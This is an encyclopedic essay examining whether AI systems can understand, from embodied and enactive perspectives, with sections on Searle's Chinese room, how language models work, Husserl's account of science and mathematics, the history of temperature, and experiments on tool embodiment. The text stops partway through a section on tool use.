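# Whether AI systems can understand, on embodied and enactive accounts of cognition

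## The question and the accounts that try to answer it

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science which hold that the body, not just the brain, shapes thinking or is part of it. Enactivism belongs to this family and goes further. It holds that a living being brings forth a meaningful world through its own activity, rather than building an inner copy of a ready-made one. Both developed in the 1980s and early 1990s in opposition to the idea that the mind is a kind of computer, so they have always had consequences for artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their best-known defenders deny that present AI systems understand anything. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by understanding, and the claim can only be assessed if they can describe understanding precisely enough for a given system to meet or fail the description.

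### Competence and understanding

A singer can learn a Finnish song by ear and get every vowel right without knowing whether it is about a wedding or a war. She has competence, meaning that she reliably produces the right output in some domain, but she lacks understanding because she does not grasp what the words mean. The gap is usually easy to expose, for example by asking her which verse to drop at a funeral, which she could not answer. Her competence does not extend beyond singing the song, and people tend to treat such narrow limits as the sign that understanding was missing.

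In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) questioned whether a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood the stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, the program could work out that he did not eat it, though the story never mentions eating. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match symbols purely by their shapes and passes other symbols out. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. Given good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks,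 so running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects many replies, two of which bear directly on embodiment. Defenders of the systems reply grant that the man does not understand Chinese, but they credit the understanding to the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Some critics respond that this would put two minds in one head, and that the English speaker's ignorance proves nothing about the Chinese speaker. Defenders of the robot reply would put the computer in a machine with cameras, wheels and arms, so that its symbols connect with real objects such as hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's output would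 only give the man more digits to process. Embodied and enactive philosophers are close in spirit to the robot reply, but many of them want a different relation between the system and its surroundings, not just extra input.

Scale may also matter. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimated how long Searle would take to do by hand the work of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Summarizing one short essay takes about 350 trillion arithmetic operations. A person who spent ten seconds on each and worked forty hours a week would need around 500 million years. They suggest that an intuition about a man with a rulebook may not hold at that scale. This warning seems right, but it only removes a reason for saying that nothing in the room understands, without giving a reason for saying that something does.

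Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't provide a criterion for understanding. Searle asks what he has with English sentences that he lacks with Chinese ones, and why nobody could give it to a machine. He answers that the brain has causal powers that produce meaning, and that any machine that understood would need equal powers, but he does not identify what those powers are.

### The computational view

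Searle's target was the computational theory of mind, which embodied and enactive philosophers criticize on different grounds. Colombo's *Computational Theory of Mind* (2026) describes it as the main paradigm in cognitive science today. Computationalists hold that thinking is information processing, in which a system takes in signals, transforms them step by step and produces behavior. On the classical version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the mind is literally a computing system, and silicon chips, neurons or pulleys and levers could all carry out the same computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in the 1960s, arguing that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behavior it leads to. On this view, a silicon-based Martian could have beliefs and pains,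 because the material matters only in that it must be able to support the right organization.

Colombo names two kinds of support for the theory: artificial computing systems have succeeded at learning, reasoning and language tasks, and computational models have been fruitful in psychology and neuroscience. The theory has several versions, including one in which thinking operates on symbols in an inner language and one in which it happens in networks of simple units whose connections change with learning. Today's AI systems descend from the network version.

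For computationalists, understanding depends on the processing that leads to an answer, not on competence alone. They can therefore agree with Ned Block, who in 1981 described possible machines that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human by conversation, and yet come nowhere near thought. But they must still say which processing amounts to understanding. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject computationalism, give a good example of how a computationalist might begin to do so. A person reads that rain is coming, knows what umbrellas do, and takes one. A language model can draw the same inference. It cannot see the rain, but neither can someone who got the forecast from a newspaper.

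A simulated addition is an addition, with the correct sum at the end, but a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A common objection to machine understanding treats simulated thought like the storm and concludes that it is not thought. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like a storm or like addition in this respect, so the objection cannot settle the question.

### The embodied and enactive family

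The oldest source is phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researchers Rafiee and Sutton (2026) trace enactive ideas to three phenomenologists. Edmund Husserl held that perceiving is attending to things as experience directly gives them, rather than assembling inner representations of them. Martin Heidegger held that people are already in the middle of practical situations that mean something to them; they do not first perceive a neutral world and then interpret it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty treated the body as the medium through which a person has a world, not as one more object in it. For all three, cognition requires someone who is already involved with things. Hubert Dreyfus applied this tradition to AI in the 1960s.

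Embodied cognition is a looser research program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* identifies three themes in it: an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire; cognitive science should replace concepts such as symbol and inference with different ones; and the body is part of the cognitive system, not just an influence on it as the orthodox view holds. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, the brain processes for sensing and moving also carry out part of higher thought, such as following a sentence. In the strong version, posture, movement, anatomy or physiology outside the nervous system also carry out part of it.

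Whether an AI system could understand without a body depends largely on whether the body is a cause of cognition or a constituent of it. Newen and Gallagher explain the difference with a car, which needs fuel to run but needs a motor to be a car at all. If the body is like fuel, something else might do its job for an AI system, perhaps the written record of people who had bodies. If it is like the motor, a system without a body cannot have that kind of cognition, however well it performs. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that some of these accounts, chiefly those that extend the mind into tools and surroundings, mistake causes for constituents. The same objection is easily raised against claims about the body. A horse's eyes, for example, sit at the sides of its head, which gives it a nearly all-round view and a narrow zone of good depth perception. This shows that the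 body shapes what a horse perceives, but it is a much larger step to say that no possible system could perceive depth without eyes, or a body, of some particular kind. One enactivist response is to deny that causing and constituting are so sharply distinct when brain, body and surroundings continually affect one another.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë developed sensorimotor enactivism, an account mainly of perception. On their view, seeing a table means having a practical mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensations change as one moves. Devices that turn a camera image into touch on the skin or tongue offer some support for this view. Newen and Gallagher describe a blind user who could recognize the shapes of a table and chairs after only hours of practice, provided that the user controlled the camera's movements. The account requires a body that moves and senses, and skill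 in linking the two. It does not explicitly require the body to be alive, so on the face of it a robot could qualify.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo base their account of cognition on life. Their approach goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book by Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, which Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in *Introduction*, describe as a synthesis of phenomenology, cognitive science, evolutionary biology, and Buddhist philosophy and psychology. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, hold that cognition depends constitutively on the living body as an autonomous system. "Autonomous" here means having processes that depend on and sustain one another, as those of a bacterium do, rather than running without supervision. An autonomous being has something at stake in its surroundings, and enactivists use the term "sense-making"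 for how it relates to them as good or bad for its own continuation. This enactivism differs from Noë's over what a perceiver brings about. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, contrasts his own idea that living beings bring forth a world with Noë's idea that perceivers enact presence, the way things show up in experience.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, argue that basic cognition, the ongoing fit between an organism's movements and its environment, has no content, meaning that nothing in it is true or false of the world. Content arises only with language and shared social practices. So on their view, basic minds require a history of active engagement, and minds that can be right or wrong about things also require membership in a culture. Newen and Gallagher point out a difficulty they call the scaling-up problem. Grasping a cup may need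 no inner representation, but radical enactivists still have to explain decision-making, memory for past events and language without inner representations, or show how social practices supply them.

### How the AI systems work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect an enormous adjustable formula, that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the process through GPT-3, because it set the pattern for later models and OpenAI became secretive soon afterwards. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about four characters. "Elephants don't play" makes five tokens. Each token becomes a list of 12,288 numbers that places it near related tokens, so "cat" is close to "tiger" in many respects but far from it in size. The lists then pass through 96 successive blocks of calculation. In each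 block, an operation called attention weighs how much each token matters to each other token and mixes their lists accordingly, and a small network transforms the result. At the end, the model scores all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The 175 billion numbers that govern these steps begin as random values. During training, the software runs the model on the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. Engineers then train a model further on examples of particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. For mathematics and programming, they also reward good written reasoning, often using another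 model to score it. After training, conversations don't change the numbers, so the model's only record of a conversation is the text that the software feeds back in.

Critics often call this autocomplete. The term accurately describes the initial training task but explains little about what the network has become. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a table of word statistics could not do the job, because no amount of text would be enough to fill it. Researchers still only partly know what happens inside the blocks.

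Engineers turn an LLM into an AI agent by adding stored notes, prompts to write a plan before acting, rounds of checking its own output, and tools such as a web browser or a programming console. Sometimes they have several models work on one another's results. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. For robots, some engineers train vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to a reward. Rafiee and Sutton note that designers usually define the reward, and that in many robots the body is little more than an interface for carrying out policies computed beforehand.

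As of late 2026, AI systems hold open conversation, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and have proved famous theorems. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose survey of tests runs to mid-2025, still reported that LLM agents scored far behind humans on extended tasks, and thought it too early to say whether they could even operate as if they were genuine agents. Rafiee and Sutton, writing in May 2026, rely less on poor scores. They argue mainly that even systems that score well lack sensorimotor engagement and standards of success that come from the system itself, so their argument is less vulnerable to improving scores. Asking further questions until competence fails worked on the singer and still finds odd failures in AI systems, but it no longer quickly settles whether they understand.

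### Three questions for every account

Each account raises three questions: what it requires for understanding, why understanding should require that, and whether anyone could tell if a system has it. Searle, for example, requires causal powers equal to the brain's. His reason is that a program alone is not enough, which, if true, shows that something more is necessary but not what it is. He also set up his case so that no conversation could reveal the difference. This didn't trouble him, because he was asking what people attribute when they attribute understanding, not how they find out. But nobody can use an answer of that kind to sort actual systems into those that understand and those that don't.

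Every creature that uncontroversially understands anything has a body, is alive and has a carbon-based chemistry. Few people would insist that understanding requires carbon, so this pattern alone cannot show that it requires a body or life either. Each account needs an argument for why the feature it treats as necessary matters, including what that feature contributes to understanding.

Enactivists acknowledge that they still have work to do on how one could tell whether an AI system understands. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean maintaining its battery state, its hardware or its learned competence, and whether a software agent with tools counts as having a body. They leave both questions open. Newen and Gallagher come closer to a checklist, though for emotion. They consider how seven features of fear would apply to Sophia, a robot that runs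 on an LLM, if it faced an aggressive dog. Sophia could have four of them: the behavior, the facial expression, the evaluation of danger and the dog as the object. It lacks bodily arousal and conscious experience, and they doubt that the social side of fear applies to it. They leave it to researchers to decide whether four features are enough. If they are, Sophia would have a new type of fear, without arousal or experience.

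## How science and mathematics arise from lived experience

Some phenomenologists and enactivists argue that physics and mathematics grow out of bodily experience and keep their meaning only through it. These fields seem to depend less on having a body than other human knowledge does. A blind chemist can use a table of boiling points as well as a sighted one, and following a proof doesn't require any particular bodily sensation. But if the phenomenologists and enactivists are right, an AI system that has been trained on every physics textbook but has never felt anything may not understand the terms it uses.

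The argument goes back to Edmund Husserl, who trained as a mathematician before he founded phenomenology. He set it out in *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, which began as lectures in Prague in 1935. *The Blind Spot* (Frank, Gleiser and Thompson, 2024) gives a detailed recent version. Adam Frank is an astrophysicist, Marcelo Gleiser is a theoretical physicist, and Evan Thompson is the enactivist philosopher who co-wrote *The Embodied Mind*. Their title compares experience to the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which seeing depends on but nobody sees.

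### From the lifeworld and back to it

Husserl thought people had misread the success of science. They had come to treat mathematical physics as the true picture of the world and everyday things as mere appearance, and so had lost sight of the everyday world that physics rests on. He called this the lifeworld, the world of tables, weather and other people that everyone shares before anyone has a theory about it. A physicist is still in it when she reads a dial or trusts a colleague's notes. Husserl called straightforward experience of the lifeworld "the ultimate foundation of all objective knowledge".

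In *Scientific Realism and Anti-Realism*, Berghofer explains why Husserl thought so. Physicists observe, experiment and infer, but no experiment in physics shows that observing is a good way to find things out. Justification has to end somewhere, and for Husserl it ends in experiences that present a thing as directly present, as seeing a cup does. The laws of nature go far beyond what anyone sees, but the reasons for believing them depend, through inferences and instruments, on what someone has seen.

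Frank and his co-authors build on this with three premises: observation is always someone's experience, scientists abstract their models from what they observe, and they test those models by observing again. They conclude that scientists refine experience but never get outside it.

A particle detector running all night in an empty building seems to be an exception to the first premise. A defender can answer that its records become evidence only when someone can read them and knows what the detector responds to. Frank and colleagues support the second premise with idealizations such as frictionless planes and perfectly isolated animal populations, which scientists reach by leaving things out of what they observe. The third premise is the least controversial, because a prediction that nobody could ever check would count for little in science.

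In an essay of 2019 for the magazine *Aeon*, Frank, Gleiser and Thompson, in *The blind spot*, break scientific method into five steps. Galileo's work on falling bodies, in which he rolled a ball down a slope, can illustrate them:

1. Scientists set aside aspects of experience on which people can't always agree, such as how things look, taste or feel. Galileo could ignore the ball's color and its heft in the hand.
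2. Using mathematics and logic, they construct an abstract model that everyone can treat as the same stable object. In Galileo's, the distance traveled grows with the square of the time.
3. They isolate and control something they can perceive and handle. He used a smooth groove with a gentle slope, so that the ball moved slowly enough to time.
4. They calculate what should happen next. In twice the time, the ball should go four times as far.
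5. They check the prediction against what they perceive. Somebody looks to see where the ball has got to.

Equipment helps at every stage by standardizing the procedure and extending what people can perceive. Although the first step removes how things look, the last can rely on looking because it uses perceptions that people rarely dispute, such as whether a ball has passed a mark. Frank and colleagues therefore take "objective" to mean true to the observations that a community of investigators agrees on, using certain tools. Many scientists would add that the ball was there whether or not anyone looked, which the three premises don't rule out.

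### What happened to warmth

The book's main illustration is temperature, which started as something people felt and ended as a quantity in statistical mechanics.

The makers of the first thermometers had to trust their bodily sense of hot and cold, and trust that other people felt much the same, because they had no other way to judge temperature. That sense is unreliable. If someone holds one hand in iced water and the other in hot water, then puts both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second.

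Investigators noticed that liquids expand as they get hotter, so they sealed some liquid in a glass tube and watched its level. The level doesn't depend on how hot something feels, so it isn't affected by what one's hand has just touched. Things that feel clearly hotter still generally push the liquid higher, so the order from colder to hotter is preserved.

Investigators next put numbers on temperature. They marked the liquid's level in the tube when water froze and when it boiled, then divided the distance between the marks. They then found that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, so they had to create steady conditions in special settings. The philosopher Robert Crease calls this shared infrastructure of rooms, tools and procedures the workshop. This step leaves out everyday circumstances such as altitude, since 100 degrees is the boiling point of pure water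 at a standard pressure. The order from colder to hotter survives, now with numbers attached, but the numbers still depend on the liquid in the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so two thermometers that agree at both fixed points can disagree in between, and comparing them doesn't show which is right.

Nineteenth-century thermodynamics defined temperature without relying on mercury or any other particular substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used an ideal heat engine, one that wastes nothing and could run in reverse. If the engine takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives up heat Q₂ to a cold one, the absolute temperatures of the two bodies stand in the same ratio, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. Between boiling and freezing water, such an engine would give up about 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in, and turn the other 100 into work. No one could build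 this engine, since every real engine wastes some heat, and the scale's zero is a limit that no real object reaches.

Statistical mechanics then removed the engine from the definition of temperature as well. In a simple gas, absolute temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Only the order from colder to hotter remains from the original sensation, now with numbers that match a good thermometer's readings.

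In *What Science Forgets*, a 2024 Nautilus interview, Thompson called abstraction from lived experience essential to science and said the problem is forgetting where it started. Frank and colleagues hold that people have forgotten this once they think thermodynamic temperature is more fundamental than felt warmth. On this point, the history seems to support them less than they suggest.

A tiled floor feels colder than the rug beside it, even when a thermometer gives the same reading for both, because the tile draws heat out of a bare foot faster. The later concept of heat thus corrects the sensation it came from and explains why that sensation misleads. Frank and his co-authors could rightly answer that people confirmed the correction by more looking and touching. But that concerns the evidence for the explanation, which itself starts with the flow of heat and uses it to account for the sensation.

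### Taking the model for the thing

Husserl used the term "surreptitious substitution" for the error people make when they mistake an abstract model for the reality from which scientists drew it, or, in his words, "take for true being what is actually a method". An example is the belief that only molecules in motion are real and that warmth is an illusion. Frank and colleagues think this error also creates a puzzle, because people who deny that felt warmth is real then wonder how molecules could ever produce it.

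Husserl called it an error mainly because scientific laws describe idealized objects, which don't exist and can't cause anything. Galileo's law of falling bodies holds exactly only where there is no air. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another. Husserl concluded that the laws are instruments for predicting, with better and better approximations, how things will behave, and that they don't describe what those things are.

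The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends a similar view of laws. She adds that the predictive models of physics work mostly inside walls, such as those of a laboratory or a battery casing, where people have arranged conditions to fit the model. Frank and his co-authors consider a gull's feather that the wind and waves carry along a beach. They argue that success inside the walls doesn't justify most people's belief that a predictive model of the feather's path must be possible in principle, even if nobody could ever write it down.

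The feather is a fair challenge, since confidence in such a model is an extrapolation, though not a wild one, because the air on the beach is the same air that engineers study in wind tunnels. The argument from idealization is weaker. A law that is exactly true of no real object can still be nearly true of many. A lead ball dropped from a roof falls almost as Galileo's law requires, and physicists can calculate how much the air slows it. If approximations improve, they must be getting closer to something, which a realist will say is the behavior of the actual ball. Husserl could accept this and still deny that the equation reveals what the ball is.

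Frank, Gleiser and Thompson (2025) argue in *How Human Experience Makes Science Possible* that the computational view of mind also confuses the map with the territory. Like the comparison of simulated thought with a simulated storm, their argument assumes that computation can only model thinking, an assumption computationalists reject.

### Geometry and sedimentation

Mathematics is a harder case, because nobody encounters its objects, such as lines without width, in the lifeworld. Husserl took up the problem in "The Origin of Geometry", a 1936 manuscript included as an appendix to the English translation of the *Crisis*. He supposed that geometry grew out of practical work such as smoothing surfaces and measuring fields. A carpenter can always make an edge a little straighter. If she imagines that improvement carried to its limit, she arrives at a perfectly straight line, which no tool could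 produce. Once people could think about such limits, they could prove things about them that no amount of measuring would establish. Husserl was asking what must have happened for geometry to mean what it does, and he neither had nor claimed evidence about the first geometers.

The Pythagorean theorem is the same in Greek, in German and in every classroom. Husserl asked how something that one person first grasped privately became available to everybody. His answer was language, and above all writing, which preserves a result even while nobody is thinking about it. But writing also lets people take results on trust. A reader may work through the proof until she sees for herself that the theorem must hold, which Husserl called reactivation, or she may just accept the theorem and use it. Over generations, results build up like layers of silt, and people use them without reliving the insights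 behind them, which Husserl called sedimentation. Some of it is unavoidable, because a mathematician who had to reactivate everything, back to geometry's origins in practical tasks like smoothing boards, would never prove anything new.

Many adults can do long division, but far fewer could explain why bringing down the next digit gives the right answer. In the *Crisis*, Husserl compared calculation by rules alone to a game of cards or chess. These adults are rather like Searle following his rulebook, but many of them could recover the reason if they had banknotes and coins to share out. They could divide the hundreds, change what is left into tens, and see why the method works.

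This makes the gap between competence and understanding fairly definite. People understand a result to the extent that they can trace it back to the insights that make it evident, and they can do this for only a few of the results they use. It is less clear whether the same test separates people from AI systems. Systems that prove new theorems can already pass it if tracing back only means producing the steps. Husserl meant that the steps become evident to someone, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check that, even with another person.

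### Arithmetic from pebbles and paths

Husserl described the route from the lifeworld to mathematics only in outline. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez tried to trace it in detail. They start from small abilities that infants seem to have, such as telling two things from three at a glance. They argue that most of the rest of mathematics comes from conceptual metaphor, a mapping that carries the structure of a familiar activity over to an abstract subject, so that people can draw the same inferences about both.

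The first part of arithmetic comes from collecting objects. Collections of different sizes become numbers, putting two collections together becomes addition, and taking objects away becomes subtraction. Adding three pebbles to a bowl of two makes the same heap as adding two to a bowl of three, so a + b = b + a. But nobody can take five pebbles from a bowl of three, so this metaphor provides no negative numbers.

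Moving along a path gives people a way to understand arithmetic, including negative numbers. The starting point becomes zero, places along the path become numbers, adding becomes walking forward, and subtracting becomes walking back. Someone who stands at 3 and takes five steps back ends up two steps behind the start, at −2.

The path also yields the rule that a negative times a negative is a positive, which puzzles many schoolchildren. Multiplying by a positive number is repetition, so 2 × (−3) is two moves of three steps to the negative side, which end at −6. But nobody can repeat a move minus two times, so Lakoff and Núñez add another image, in which multiplying by −1 is a half turn around the starting point that carries every place to its mirror image on the other side. To find (−2) × (−3), one starts with 2 × (−3), at −6, and makes the half turn to 6. They use the same image for imaginary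 numbers. Since i² is −1, multiplying by i twice must make a half turn, so multiplying by i once can be a quarter turn.

A mathematician can prove that (−2) × (−3) = 6 without using the half turn. Since 3 + (−3) = 0, it follows that (−2) × (3 + (−3)) = 0. Multiplying out the brackets gives (−2) × 3 + (−2) × (−3) = 0. The first term is −6, so the second has to be 6. Unlike the half turn, this proof shows that no other answer is possible if the usual rule for brackets is to hold for negative numbers. Lakoff and Núñez could reply that the rule itself came from handling objects, because two heaps of seven pebbles contain the same pebbles as two heaps of three and two of four. That is a plausible account of the rule's origin, but handling objects didn't require anyone to extend it to negative numbers. Mathematicians extended it to keep the system consistent.

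Mathematicians who reviewed the book raised related doubts. Joseph Auslander, in *American Scientist*, found it hard to imagine a metaphor for raising a real number to a complex power. James Madden, in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, thought the book gave a thin account of mathematical work, in which people mostly form concepts and draw inferences, and rarely look for patterns or refine conjectures.

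Lakoff and Núñez also conclude that people can know only the mathematics that human minds produce, and that belief in any other kind is a matter of faith. But seventeen pebbles could not have formed several equal rows of two or more, even before anyone existed to arrange them.

### The realist reply

A general objection to this line of argument, illustrated by the pebbles, is that where knowledge comes from does not determine what it is about. Just as a voyage that begins and ends in Lisbon may have gone to Brazil, science may begin and end in experience and still describe things that exist whether or not anyone experiences them.

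The biologist Jerry Coyne replied to the *Aeon* essay in *More science-dissing from two scientists and a philosopher* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019). He appeals to successful predictions and to evidence that ducks respond to the same things people do. Water that freezes for people also freezes for ducks, and a mallard hen takes fright at the same heron that people see near her chicks. If creatures with such different minds respond to the same things, something is probably there. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of the argument from success in 1975. He argued that only a miracle could explain why science works so well if realism were false.

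A successful theory can be wrong about what exists. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. His result still helped Kelvin construct the absolute temperature scale. Berghofer lists caloric among the abandoned entities that make some philosophers doubt today's theories too. Realists usually answer that later theories come closer to the truth, and that we should believe the parts that survive a change of theory, as Carnot's limit did.

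Frank and colleagues accept that some scientific models work much better than others and that people can test this. They don't claim that science is arbitrary, but they deny that such tests ever reveal nature as it is in itself. An exchange about their book shows how hard it is to hold this position consistently. Segall (2024), in *Review of "The Blind Spot"*, is sympathetic to the project but accuses them of making the error they criticize when they write that the Earth "really" goes around the Sun. Thompson replied that the Sun-centered model is superior, and that "really" means relative to that model. Segall asked by what standard it is superior, since Ptolemy's Earth-centered model predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's until Kepler and Newton improved the mathematics.

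Berghofer's chapter suggests judging models by how much they explain. An Earth-centered model can fit any observed planetary motion if it adds enough circles upon circles, but it explains nothing else, whereas Newton derived both orbits and the fall of bodies on Earth from a single law. Thompson could well accept that standard. A realist would then ask why one model does so much better in so many different cases. The simplest explanation is that the Earth does go around the Sun, and adding "relative to the better model" doesn't provide another explanation.

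The argument from experience works better against a bolder kind of realism. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars claimed that the common-sense world of physical objects is unreal, and that science alone is the measure of what exists. Berghofer argues that this view undermines itself. People found the evidence for particles by reading instruments, and if everyday objects are illusions, so are the instruments. This seems a good reason not to dismiss everyday experience wholesale, though physics could still correct that experience in places, as with the tiled floor. The argument is also compatible with believing in electrons. Some interpreters think Husserl's principles require agnosticism about anything too small to perceive, but Berghofer replies that inference can justify belief in things nobody could ever see.

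### Whether the thesis is trivial

If a phenomenologist can believe in electrons and a moving Earth, it is fair to ask what the thesis rules out. Everyone agrees that scientists have experiences. A reader commenting on Coyne's post at Why Evolution Is True distinguished the truism that people use their own concepts to understand the world from the controversial claim that they can never step outside those concepts. Against the latter, the reader pointed out that hydrogen and oxygen react to form water whatever units chemists choose.

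Berghofer describes a similar dilemma for perspectivism, the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some human vantage point. If the facts themselves depend on the vantage point, perspectivism is a form of anti-realism. If only the theories depend on it, because fallible people make them, then moderate realists already accept perspectivism. He looks for a solution in QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which a quantum state expresses someone's expectations about her own future experiences and doesn't describe the outside world. If QBism is right, the experiencing subject has a place in physics itself. But he acknowledges that most philosophers of physics prefer interpretations that give observers no role, so this solution depends on an unresolved dispute.

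Frank draws a more practical consequence, telling Nautilus that cosmologists accept infinitely many unobservable universes because they have built up abstractions too far from experience. But a physicist doesn't need Husserl's philosophy to reject those universes, and can do so because nobody can test for them.

Frank and colleagues write in the book that concrete bodily experiences "anchor the abstractions and remain necessary for them to be meaningful". This is a substantive claim about what it takes to grasp a concept, and people can accept or reject it whatever they think about the nature of reality. It is also the claim that matters most for AI, because it suggests that a system could calculate temperatures perfectly and still not know what the numbers were about.

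The history of temperature supports this claim only in part. It shows that a community had to start from felt warmth to arrive at the concept, but not that every later user of the concept must have felt warmth too. A few people are born with a nerve disorder that leaves them unable to feel heat or cold, and there is no obvious reason why one of them couldn't become a good physicist and understand temperature. She could still see frost and steam, and burn her hand without feeling the heat, so she has far more to go on than a system that has only read about such things. But her case suggests that the anchor need not be the experience that first gave rise to the concept. The history of temperature doesn't settle whether other people's written descriptions could serve as an anchor.

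## How tools and techniques reshape experience

People who have lived with thermometers for years can often step outside on a winter morning and feel that it is about five degrees. The bodily sense of warmth led people to develop the thermometer, which then gave them a new way to perceive the cold. Phenomenologists and enactivists think that tools and techniques regularly change the bodily experience they came from. If so, people who think with AI systems may come to think and perceive differently. It is less obvious whether the system would gain any understanding by taking part.

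### The cane and the hammer

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty describes how a blind man who has become used to his cane perceives things through it and no longer perceives the cane itself. When the cane touches a curb, he feels the curb at the cane's tip, without first noticing a pressure in his palm and working out that a curb must be there.

Heidegger had drawn a similar distinction in *Being and Time* (1927). A carpenter hammering smoothly thinks about the shelf she is building and hardly notices the hammer, which is then "ready-to-hand". If the head works loose, the hammer becomes "unready-to-hand", meaning she can still use it but has to attend to it. If she puts it down and considers its weight or color, it is "present-at-hand", an object with properties. Heidegger thought that smooth use was the basic way people deal with things and that the other two ways derive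 from it.

Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's account of tool use against the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, whose programs stored knowledge of a hammer as a list of facts about its size, weight and material. But his argument depends on Heidegger being right about experience, and for decades the only test was whether readers recognized their own experience in the description, which some did not.

### A mouse that stops working

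Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for this change in the laboratory. Six students used a computer mouse to herd a dot that kept moving away from the pointer, while counting aloud backward by threes. About halfway through each one-minute round, the pointer jumped around its proper position for three seconds, which made the mouse hard to use but not useless. A sensor on the hand recorded its movements.

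The researchers tested whether small variations in the hand's acceleration were related to much earlier ones. They turned the measurements into a running total, divided it into windows of n measurements, and calculated how far the total typically deviated from a straight line fitted to each window. This deviation, F(n), grows roughly as n^α. If α is 0.5, each variation is independent of the earlier ones. If α is between 0.5 and 1, the variations are correlated over long stretches of time, and at 1 they form 1/f noise. During normal play, α was well above 0.5. It fell close to 0.5 while the mouse malfunctioned and rose again afterward.

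Dotov and his co-authors took long-range correlation as a sign that a system's parts continually alter one another rather than each doing a fixed job. They concluded that hand and mouse form a single system during smooth play, and that the fault partly breaks it up. In a second experiment, the fault lasted six seconds, and they measured how fast participants counted. They excluded four of the thirteen participants because two lost control of the dot and two forgot to start counting again. The other nine counted far more slowly during the fault, then returned to their earlier pace.

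The slower counting fits Heidegger's description, but it also fits almost any theory of attention, since a harder game leaves less attention for arithmetic. The researchers acknowledged that they had tracked attention only indirectly. They inferred the participants' experience of the mouse from their movements and counting.

A year later, Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, conceded that a system of separate parts can also produce 1/f noise. They reanalyzed the movements with a measure they considered more reliable, which shows how widely the scaling varies between small and large fluctuations. This spread narrowed as they had predicted, from an average of 0.236 before the fault to 0.202 during it, but it was still 0.199 afterward, when the mouse was working normally again. They suggested that the fault had tired the participants.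 If a narrower spread means that the mouse is no longer part of the system, then it was still not part of the system at the end of the round, even though α and the counting had both recovered.

In *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test with 74 students. About half played a similar game with a mouse, and the rest moved the cursor by sliding a gloved hand across the table while cameras tracked it. The expected pattern appeared in 98 percent of mouse recordings and 97 percent of hand recordings, and the spread was wider with the mouse. The researchers think the wider spread may reflect the richer interactions of a mind that has incorporated a tool. However, no student used a tool that failed to become transparent, so the study can't show that the pattern would be missing in that case. A mouse also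 slides differently from a hand, which may account for some of the difference.

### What using a tool does to the arm

Research on canes and grabbers gives clearer results. *Tool-use* (Martel, Cardinali and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies of the space close to the body, where the brain combines touch with sight and sound. In one study, blindfolded sighted people explored with a cane for a few minutes. Their near-body space stretched along the cane but had shrunk back by the next day. For blind people who used a cane every day, this space reached toward the tip as soon as they held one. When they held only a handle of the same weight, it stayed around the hand. These results are close to what Merleau-Ponty described, including his point that a blind man must be used to his cane.

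*The Embodiment of Objects* describes an experiment by Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues on the body schema, the working record of the body's size and position that the brain uses to control movement. After using a mechanical grabber 40 centimeters long, participants reached for things with a bare hand as if their arms were longer, though their grip was unchanged. When blindfolded and touched on the elbow and the middle fingertip, they pointed to places farther apart than they had before using the grabber.

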